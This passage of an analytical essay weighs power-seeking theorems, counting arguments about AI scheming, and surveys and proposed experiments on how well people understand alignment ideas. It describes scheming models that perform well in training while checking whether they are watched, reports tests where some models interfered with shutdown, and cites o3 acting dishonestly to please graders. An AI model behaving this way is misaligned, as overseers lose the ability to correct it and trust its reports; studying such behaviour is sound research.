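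Training a system with rewards doesn't by definition make it seek reward, but some trained systems do seem to learn to please their graders. This doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader to protect some other aim. Nor does it show that the theorems apply to these models. A model that follows a grader's taste in code is very different from an agent that perfectly maximises a reward function, and nothing in the experiment suggests that all arrangements of rewards are equally likely.

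### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether anyone has shown enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity, and distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
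- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, to Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, that agents are likely to pursue these things far enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad, who had already published five challenges to the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the theorems establish this claim. A system might resist shutdown while pursuing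 a harmful plan, but that doesn't explain why it would have such a plan.

He also describes a problem with counting outcomes. Suppose developers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the system can move between but never leave. In the drinks example, adding nine dreams would bring the total to twelve outcomes. Dreaming would then be optimal for three quarters of reward functions, the same share for which continuing was optimal before.

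If we accept this result, we have an easy way to make AI safe. Objecting that a sensible agent would see the dreams as much the same means giving up the assumption that every outcome counts separately, which the conclusion about shutdown also relied on. This is a serious problem for using the theorems to make predictions, though it doesn't affect the proofs.

Thorstad makes a similar point about rearranging values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to arrange the values that would make him a criminal, without making him more likely to commit a crime. In terms of the earlier formula, his upbringing makes $w$ grow along with $n$.

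He is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of what it would do with real power, particularly if its honesty can depend on its prediction of what a grader wants.

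### A smaller claim with a proof

Tarsney defends a version of the thesis that avoids some of these difficulties. His agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever gives the best result on average, judged by their own goals. He represents ignorance about those goals with a random utility function that treats all outcomes alike in advance and allows any of them to be the agent's favourite. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same prospects and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with such a utility function is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Extra options can't make an agent's best option worse, and for some goals they make it better.

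The drinks example fits this result if the system can also continue and shut down later, and if it treats the two shutdowns as the same outcome. Continuing is then better for three quarters of reward functions and equally good for the rest. If the system tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it continues seven eighths of the time. Dividing shutdown into nine dreams wouldn't make continuing worse under any reward function, as long as all the dreams remained available later. But an agent that cares about stopping when asked would not treat the two shutdowns as the same. Tarsney notes that applying the result to survival requires some idealisation.

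A stronger result is that practically every agent with any preferences would choose a position that lets it improve on its prospects in every direction, as more money or computing power might.

The results may not apply when a choice involves giving something up, as real choices usually do. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. With four possible outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that cares only about getting one outcome prefers the second. We can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

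The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power because, whatever its goal, being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any alternative. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of such power than that of one that has to compete with many others. The risks and drawbacks of seeking that power might still deter such an AI.

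Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he isn't sure how much weight the argument for catastrophe deserves. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone sharing a pizza would go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Someone who accepted all of Tarsney's proofs and Thorstad's objections would still need to find out what goals training produces and how strongly those goals count against taking power.

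### Treating the argument as proof

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei thinks AI is dangerous, but he criticises people who conclude from arguments about power-seeking that it will inevitably destroy humanity. In his view, they mistake a vague argument with many hidden assumptions for a definitive proof, and people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories turn out to be wrong. One hidden assumption, he argues, is that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

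Some critics accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, and Yudkowsky objected to his description of a paperclip maximiser as monomaniacal. This objection has some merit, because Tarsney's proofs work equally well for an agent that values a thousand things, all of which resources can help with. Having many motives matters only if some weigh against taking power, as Thorstad's respect for the law does. Amodei is right that the argument isn't a proof, but that doesn't refute it.

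In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi thought the essay under discussion was good in many respects and aimed at people who know the basics but haven't thought much about them. Such readers are the most likely to swing from "the theorems prove it" to "an expert has debunked it" without checking the assumptions behind either claim.

Researchers have tested language models in invented situations where the models could interfere with an attempt to switch them off, and some did. These findings are about particular models and situations, and they don't confirm the theorems. A model might interfere because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, or because it was imitating stories about AI.

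| Version of the claim | Standing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever an AI wants, it will want to survive | Slogan, false as stated | Some goals favour shutdown |
| Survival and resources help with a wide range of goals (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Informal argument, widely accepted | Being useful doesn't mean that agents will pursue them |
| Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions (Turner and colleagues) | Theorem, under stated conditions | Covers optimal agents and gives every arrangement of rewards an equal vote |
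| The same tendency holds for retargetable decision-makers (Turner and Tadepalli) | Theorem | Doesn't cover which settings developers will choose |
| Trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations (Krakovna and Kramar) | Derived under simplifying assumptions | Training picks at random among the goals that fit |
| Random agents tend to choose positions that add options and remove none (Tarsney) | Theorem | Real choices usually remove some options |
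| Some language models resist shutdown in tests | Experimental finding | Particular models and invented situations |
| Advanced training will produce agents that seek power over the world (Turner and Tadepalli) | Speculation | Depends on what goals training produces |
| A wide range of AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently | Informal argument, disputed by Thorstad | Needs agents whose other goals don't hold them back |

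## The counting argument in popular explanations

Many explainers argue that an AI will probably end up with the wrong goal because far more wrong goals than right ones would fit its training. Researchers call this a counting argument. In its simplest form, it also implies that neural networks almost never learn anything useful, which is false. Better versions exist, but nobody can yet do the counting they require. A reader who has learned only the simple version can see why a good test score doesn't guarantee that a system will behave well elsewhere, but has no basis for saying how likely the system is to behave badly.

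### Teal lines and black shapes

The article "Deadly By Default" was written by someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Newcomers often ask whether AI systems just do what we tell them to do, and the article replies that developers select systems rather than instruct them. No programmer writes a line of code that means "give honest answers". Developers run tests that roughly capture what they want and keep the systems that do better.

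In a drawing that illustrates this, teal lines stand for the tests, and a black shape that fits them stands for the system the developers hoped to grow. Several other black shapes fit the lines just as well but look different elsewhere. The article says that even if the gaps between the lines were closed, the shape could grow out of the page into a third dimension. It also compares AI systems with children who appear to obey the rules until they leave home, but warns against taking this too far, since it might suggest that the systems are necessarily self-aware.

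The author quoted the article at length in an online discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A critic had asked why training an AI isn't more like breeding animals than like natural selection, since breeders choose the traits they want. The author replied that natural selection left tigers bright orange, which humans easily notice, because deer and other prey can't easily tell orange from green. Developers may likewise fail to see some of the traits they are training into an AI.

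### The argument in steps

The analogy suggests an argument like this:

1. Many different systems would do equally well in the same training.
2. Most of them would do something the developers don't want in situations that the training didn't cover.
3. Training is no more likely to produce one of these systems than another.
4. So training will probably produce a system that does something the developers don't want.

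The article argues for the first two steps. It never states the third, though it comes close when it denies that any "extra magic" helps a system figure out what it is supposed to do. Without the third step, we can conclude only that we can't tell from the tests which system we have.

A lamp with three switches shows what the third step implies. Each switch can be up or down, so there are eight combinations. A rule specifies whether the lamp is on for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Suppose the lamp really comes on whenever the first switch is up, and a learner has seen six of the eight combinations. Four rules still fit, because the lamp could be on or off for each of the two unseen combinations.

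Only one of the four rules is right about both unseen combinations. Two are right about one of them, and the last is wrong about both. If all four are equally likely, the learner has a one in four chance of finding the true rule, and on average it will get half of the unseen combinations right, no better than flipping a coin. It has learned nothing about these two combinations from the six it has seen, and seeing a seventh wouldn't help it predict the eighth.

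Most people would do better, because "the first switch works the lamp" is the obvious guess. The other three rules add exceptions without any evidence for them.

### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a network that researchers trained to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

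$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.1\times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The network trained on 992 problems. About $2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ rules answer all of them correctly, whatever they answer on the rest. If these rules were equally likely, the network would on average get one in 19,999 of the unseen problems right, or about 5,000 out of nearly 100 million. But networks trained on this task generalize to new problems. By the same counting argument, larger networks should do worse on new examples because they can represent more of the wrong rules, but they usually do better.

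Networks can represent rules that fit their training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on new examples. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on others. An ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of new examples right, even though its weights were close to those of networks that failed.

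The third step is therefore false for neural networks. Training strongly favours some rules over others and, roughly speaking, it favours simple ones.

A simple rule isn't always the one people want, as "white with four legs" and CoinRun's "go right" showed. Belrose and Pope overstate the case when they write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize as humans want. One commenter objected that people have instead become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize, and collect different data when it goes wrong, as happened with CoinRun.

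### Scheming and restaurants

The addition example was aimed at a more specific argument. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether an advanced AI might do well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer would need a goal closely tied to gold coins or to the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because with any of these goals it might collect the coins now in order to gain power later. The strict counting argument is that, since many more goals are compatible with scheming, training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

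Carlsmith explains this argument but doesn't rely on it. If there are ten Chinese restaurants in town for every Mexican one, that doesn't make it ten times as likely that Bob ate Chinese food last night, because Bob may prefer Mexican. Training may likewise select for one class of system. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training won't produce a schemer. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation and has been through ordinary training on varied real-world tasks. That estimate also reflects many considerations besides counting.

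Belrose and Pope reply that a network can also memorise its training examples and fail on everything else in many ways. A hazy counting argument would have given us reason to take that possibility seriously too, and for years many researchers did. This is a good objection to treating the count as strong evidence. But taking a possibility seriously requires less evidence, and it was reasonable to worry that large networks would memorise before anyone had trained them.

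They also argue that training gives an AI many habits for particular situations, some of which people call a goal, rather than picking one goal from a list. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched through more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the managers. The example shows that a system can search hard for a high score without pursuing the corresponding goal in the world. It doesn't rule out AIs that have goals, and people, whose brains also run on learned habits, do sometimes scheme.

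Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That doesn't follow from refuting the counting argument, because if an argument provides no evidence, we should go back to whatever we would have believed without it. Their low figure therefore depends on separate claims about which networks training favours, and they defend those claims only briefly.

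### The choice of what to count

The third step relies on the principle of indifference, the idea that we should treat outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to expect one over another. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a classic puzzle to show what can go wrong. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use.

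Counts of possible AI systems depend on a similar choice. One commenter argued that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description that doesn't build in a lot of specific information. But developers do build in such information, through billions of training examples. The post's author notes that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty. The author still thinks counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train a system. That seems a better conclusion than the "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title.

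In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to one used by creationists, who count the possible proteins, say that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution couldn't have found a working one by chance. The comparison works against the third step, since neither evolution nor training draws at random, but it works less well against Carlsmith. Selection explains why living things function, but a schemer would also function well in training.

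### Counting settings

Evan Hubinger agreed that counting rules doesn't work, but said Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the network's weights, because many settings can produce the same rule. His example was a set of points on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, including the shortest one with any amount of irrelevant text added to it, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and countless ways to memorise the points and do anything elsewhere.

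In the lamp example, suppose the learner's memory has ten binary digits, and each rule leaves free the digits it doesn't need. "First switch", the true rule, needs three digits, leaving seven free, which gives $2^7 = 128$ settings. Each rule with one exception needs six digits and has 16 settings, and the rule with two exceptions needs nine and has 2. The true rule now has 128 of the 162 settings, or 79%, instead of one in four. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a count can predict successful learning.

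The same method might still favour schemers, as Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. Making helpfulness the goal uses up digits. A schemer's goal can be whatever happens to be in that part of the memory, because almost any goal would lead it to give the right answers during training. If a goal takes six digits, there are 64 goals. One is the intended goal, and the other 63 could all belong to schemers. But schemers may also need extra machinery, for instance to check whether anyone is watching. If that takes $s$ digits, then

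$$\frac{\text{settings that scheme}}{\text{settings that don't}}=\frac{63}{2^s}.$$

With no extra machinery, schemers outnumber the others 63 to 1. If the machinery takes six digits, the numbers are about even, and if it takes ten, the others outnumber schemers by about 16 to 1.

Byrnes thinks that a very powerful AI would be able to plan and deceive anyway, which would keep $s$ small. He accepts that deception also takes more computation, which counts against it, though perhaps very little. Carlsmith leans the other way. He estimates that picking out one goal from $2^{50}$ concepts would take at most 50 parameters in a network with a trillion, so a schemer saves almost nothing by having a simpler goal. He guesses that the extra reasoning would outweigh this saving.

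The two treatments of those 50 parameters can't both be right. Saving 50 parameters frees a negligible amount of space, but if training resembles drawing settings at random and each parameter stores one binary digit, it changes the odds by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion. To choose between the two treatments, we would need to know why training favours simple networks, which researchers understand poorly. Hubinger himself said that we don't understand the settings of real networks well enough to count them effectively.

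### Deceptive behaviour in recent models

Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 suggested that some recent models act dishonestly if they think a grader rewards it. Working out what a grader rewards takes some of the abilities that a schemer would need, so these abilities are no longer hypothetical.

But scheming also requires a particular motive. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from systems that only want the reward for their current task. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two, but Carlsmith suggests that honest tests might. A system that wants only the immediate reward should reveal its motives if doing so earns more reward, while a schemer has a reason to keep hiding them.

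These findings also give little support to the counting argument. The models learned to please graders, which someone could have predicted by asking what the training rewarded, rather than adopting arbitrary goals from a long list. But the findings also make the addition example less reassuring, because a network that learns to add has nobody to please. As developers get more of their models' abilities from rewards and fewer from imitating human text, mistakes in the rewards probably matter more.

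### Does writing for beginners excuse it?

The critic in the discussion of the book also believes that AI could well kill everyone, and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors. The critic complained that the shapes analogy gives a bad reason for a conclusion that may be true. The complexity of a black shape makes no difference in the article's drawing, but complexity matters a great deal in real training. The article's author had said there was no room to deal with simplicity. The critic replied that simplicity can't be an afterthought, because whether the simplest system that fits the data is a dangerous one is what needs explaining.

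The author answered that they had believed the article when writing it and still did, with slightly less confidence, so it wasn't a convenient falsehood for beginners. Networks do favour simple rules, but not strongly enough to remove the problem. A colleague at MIRI added that the conclusion holds anyway, because if developers don't know which data to choose, the simplest system that fits the data may still be one they didn't want.

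The colleague's argument is better than the one in the drawing, but it is a different argument. The critic compared the analogy to arguing that all squares are rectangles because all squares and all rectangles are quadrilaterals. The premises and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would also show that all rectangles are squares.

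The two arguments also lead to different expectations. If training were as unpredictable as the drawing suggests, training the same system twice might produce very different goals. The critic cites evidence that separate training runs often produce similar networks, so that one network can use another's internal representations. If the problem is instead the choice of data and rewards, developers and regulators should examine those.

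It is only partly right to defend the analogy as a simplification of a sound but harder argument. Hubinger and Byrnes have shown what that argument would look like, but its conclusion depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Hubinger had a similar problem with a talk in which he said there was "essentially only one" fully aligned model of a certain kind. Critics pointed out that this can't be true if he was counting settings, and he replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

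The missing point also doesn't seem too hard for beginners. The critic gives the example of a child who sees part of a box on either side of a tree trunk and assumes there is one box, not two identical ones that happen to line up. The colleague at MIRI suggested a new version of the analogy that takes no longer to read than the original. In it, developers draw the teal lines, training finds every regularity in them, including some that people can't see, and the black shape follows them all.

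The critic initially gave Belrose and Pope's essay a very high rating of +9, while openly admitting to not understanding what a correct counting argument would look like. During the debate, Byrnes explained one, and the critic lowered the rating to +1. Most readers of an explainer never have such an exchange.

### What the analogy supports

Someone who knows only the shapes can correctly infer that passing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike the test. She could use this to explain why the white-cat program failed, and she would be right to ask what a system's tests left out.

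The analogy would mislead her if she used it to make predictions. If she took the drawing literally, she would have to predict that a network that has seen 992 additions will almost certainly get new ones wrong. She also can't infer that a dangerous system is likely, since the drawing doesn't show which shapes training favours. Because the argument involves counting, she may mistake it for a mathematical result. It is an informal argument, with a false premise in its simplest version and unknown quantities in its better ones.

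A reader who knows only the addition example can make the opposite mistake. The example shows that networks often generalize well, but the unseen problems were still additions, and people could check every answer. It doesn't show how a network will behave when it has learned that someone is checking.

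## The survey of 111 AI experts, and the test nobody has run

Severin Field's survey of AI experts comes closer than any other study to measuring how well people know alignment ideas, but it recorded only how familiar the experts said they were with a few terms. Experts who said they knew the terms tended to be somewhat more worried about AI, though learning the terms wouldn't necessarily worry the others. In other studies, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge matched their test scores poorly, but none of those tests covered alignment ideas. An experiment with about 300 readers could show whether explainers create an illusion of understanding.

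### Who answered, and what they knew

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About a tenth replied. These 111 respondents included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

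Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from alignment. The five possible answers ran from "never heard of it" to "know it well". These are the results for the alignment terms, with the middle column worked out by subtraction:

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
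| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In the abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little, and an unknown share of the remaining 63% had heard of it but knew nothing more. So the survey doesn't show that most AI experts had never heard of the term, although anyone who reads only the abstract will think it does.

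An expert can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the same experts, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Many of them presumably do this every week. Likewise, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have held a belief close to that thesis without knowing the term.

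### Does unfamiliarity explain a lack of concern?

Field suggests, based on modest correlations, that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (r = −0.30) or that people overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23). These correlations account for about 9% and 5% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity had almost no relation to agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (r = 0.09), which was the most direct statement of concern. About 77% of all respondents agreed with that statement, so many people who didn't know alignment terms must have agreed too.

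The safety researchers may account for much of the pattern. They knew the alignment terms better than the other groups and were far more worried. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of the ten rated these statements.

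A few people can make a large difference in a survey this small. Among the 23% of experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But that 15% is only about four of 26 people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, since their average answer was 1.29. If all seven knew the term, then four of the other 19 people who knew it agreed, or 21%. That is still below 41%, but with 19 people the gap could well be chance.

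Even a solid correlation wouldn't show which came first. Someone who hears that AI might be catastrophic and finds it plausible has more reason to read on and pick up the vocabulary than someone who finds it silly.

Unconcerned experts may also have other priorities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the survey suggests they are not. A researcher might name surveillance or job losses because they seem more urgent, even if she could explain instrumental convergence. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* offers another explanation, based on its author's experience: many people in machine learning implicitly expect things to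 go well by default, and see no need to change anything until the evidence is overwhelming. Teaching either group the vocabulary might not change their minds.

### What happened when experts read something

Field's survey also included a small experiment. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four passages:

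- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario about the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which avoids existential risk and served as the baseline

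Afterwards, people agreed slightly less that others overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. The changes were too small and uncertain to show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage.

If unfamiliarity were the main reason for the lack of concern, a passage by Russell might have shifted opinions more than it did. But a few minutes' reading may not teach much, and we can't tell whether readers learned anything, because Field asked whether the arguments were plausible and convincing. Readers rated Russell's highest, but those ratings measure agreement. A reader could find the passage convincing while misunderstanding it, or understand every step and reject the conclusion.

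A later study is slightly more relevant to the illusion because it measured confidence. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a longer discussion with Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Their average confidence in these estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, average confidence rose by 0.80.

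After about an hour, newcomers felt considerably surer about a question on which experts disagree widely. This could be an illusion, or they could have learned something that justified more confidence. Kestin and Soares didn't test comprehension, and being sure of a probability isn't the same as feeling that one understands an argument. They also found no significant relation between earlier exposure to the arguments and people's estimates before the talk. This is some evidence against Field's explanation, but it is weak because everyone there had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

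### Self-ratings beside test scores

A familiarity rating can't reveal an illusion of understanding without something to compare it with. Adding an invented term to the list, such as "lateral goal damping", would at least have shown how many respondents claimed to know it. Field would have had to test the respondents to find out whether they understood the real terms.

Researchers have done this for general knowledge of AI. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) gave 514 adults in Germany a multiple-choice test and asked them to rate their own abilities. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.04, which is almost zero. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined this result with two others and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies come from one research programme, and the figures reported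 for the largest study are inconsistent with each other.

*Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* (Liu, Zhang and Pan, 2026) found a somewhat higher correlation, 0.265, between students' ratings of themselves and their performance on realistic problems. It tested 1,206 mechanical engineering students in China. In one problem, the student had to notice that an AI had analysed a cantilever, which has a support at only one end, as though it had supports at both. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) found a correlation of −0.39, but in a class of 13 students, where it could easily be chance.

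These results show that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, but a low correlation doesn't show overconfidence. If every student expected to get exactly three more answers right than they did, the correlation would be perfect and every student would be overconfident. A correlation can also be low because the ratings and the test cover different things. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked 288 teachers in Taiwan to rate statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". One test question asked which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. A teacher could truthfully agree with the statement and still get the question wrong. The correlations in that study ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

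Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into groups with similar patterns of ratings and scores. Among the 186 teachers who had already had some AI-literacy instruction, they identified a group of 75 who mildly overestimated themselves. They found no such group among the uninstructed teachers. That would fit the idea that a little instruction raises confidence faster than ability. But the teachers who sought instruction may have been more confident to begin with, and 38 other instructed teachers underestimated themselves. The discussion section also describes overestimation as milder in the instructed group than in the uninstructed one, which is hard to reconcile with the results.

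In *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*, six of the 13 interview sources similarly pointed to inflated self-assessment among healthcare staff, who claimed "high knowledge" of AI but understood it only at the level of popular science. Readers of alignment explainers could make the same mistake.

### A test for readers of explainers

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could recruit people who know little about alignment and randomly give each of them an explainer on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's original paper, or the same explainer with exercises. All three groups should spend the same total time, with rereading in place of the exercises, so that extra study time can't explain a difference. Each reader would then go through these steps:

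1. Rate her understanding from 1 to 7 and predict how many of 20 questions about new material she will answer correctly.
2. Write an explanation, then give the rating and the prediction again. A random half of each group would explain a sewing machine instead, because Meyers and colleagues found that explaining almost anything makes people more modest.
3. Sort 12 new cases.
4. Label 8 claims as theorems, experimental findings, informal arguments or analogies.
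5. Return four weeks later, predict her score again, and answer 20 different questions of the same difficulty.

The cases need to include some that only appear to fit the thesis. A box-counting robot that recharges before it starts work does fit, because a full battery helps with almost any task. A program that refuses to close because its programmer rewarded it for every second it ran does not, because staying on is not a means to something else. A chess program that sacrifices its queen to force checkmate does not fit either, because the sacrifice is a means that is useless for most other goals. A reader who has learned only that "AI will want to survive" would probably get the second case wrong.

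Such questions could be modeled on the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice physics test of students' commonsense ideas about force. According to *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026), tests of this kind mainly measure understanding, not the ability to state facts. Several specialists should first answer the alignment questions independently, and the researchers should drop any the specialists disagree on. For some questions about inner misalignment, the right answer would have to be "it depends on the definition."

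Readers must also do the work themselves. Liu and colleagues told their students not to use AI but couldn't check. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) examines AI agents that fill in online surveys meant for people. Its survey included a question designed to catch bots and another about whether participants had used AI, with a promise that an honest answer wouldn't affect their pay. Supervising the test in person would be safer, and a course provider such as BlueDot Impact could probably arrange it.

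The main result would be the gap between each reader's predicted and actual score. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of Canadian survey data, avoids such difference scores because they correlate mechanically with the test score. A reader who is unlucky on the test will look overconfident for that reason alone. Researchers could still compare averages between randomly assigned groups, but they couldn't conclude from the same scores that the weakest readers are the most overconfident. To check that, they could use one test to identify the weak readers and the other to measure their overconfidence.

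### How many readers it would take

The number of readers depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they compare the average gap in two groups, accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of $d$ standard deviations. The number needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a difference of 0.4 standard deviations,

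$$n=\frac{2\times 7.84}{0.16}=98,$$

so about 100 readers per group, or 300 in all. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 questions, a difference of 0.4 is 2 questions out of 20. That seems large enough to matter, and it is slightly smaller than the differences Deslauriers and colleagues found between lectures and active classes.

Comparing all three pairs of groups makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction raises the requirement to about 131 readers per group. If a quarter of them don't come back after four weeks, the researchers need about 175 per group at the start. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take four times as many readers as a difference of 0.4. By the same formula, Field's groups of about 22 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 or more, although having ratings from before and after the reading would have helped somewhat. The lack of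 a clear effect there is therefore weak evidence that reading makes no difference.

### Results that would count against the illusion

Before collecting any data, the researchers should say what would change their minds. The clearest evidence against the illusion would be that people who read the explainer predict their scores accurately. If the gap between predicted and actual scores has a standard deviation of 5 questions, then with 100 readers the margin of error on the average gap is about one question either way. An average gap of zero would practically rule out an average overestimate of 2 questions. Failing to find a significant difference between groups would be much weaker evidence.

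A drop in readers' self-ratings after explaining is, by itself, weak evidence of an illusion of understanding. If readers lower their ratings and then sort 11 of the 12 cases correctly, they understood the idea and rated themselves too low.

The illusion might also be real but not caused by explainers. If readers of Bostrom's paper overestimate their scores by as much as readers of the explainer, easy writing isn't the cause. If they overestimate less, the reason could be that the paper is harder to read or that it includes conditions the explainer leaves out. To find out which, researchers would need to test another version of the explainer that keeps the easy prose but restores the conditions.

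The average gap could also hide a problem. A reader might predict 14 and score 14 by sorting every case correctly but mislabelling most of the claims. She would have judged her overall understanding correctly, but could still mistake an informal argument for a theorem. The researchers should therefore ask for separate predictions for the cases and the claims. On the retest, they should look for readers whose scores have fallen while their predictions have stayed the same, because people who forget an article's details may still remember finding it clear.

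## Exercise lists written for alignment

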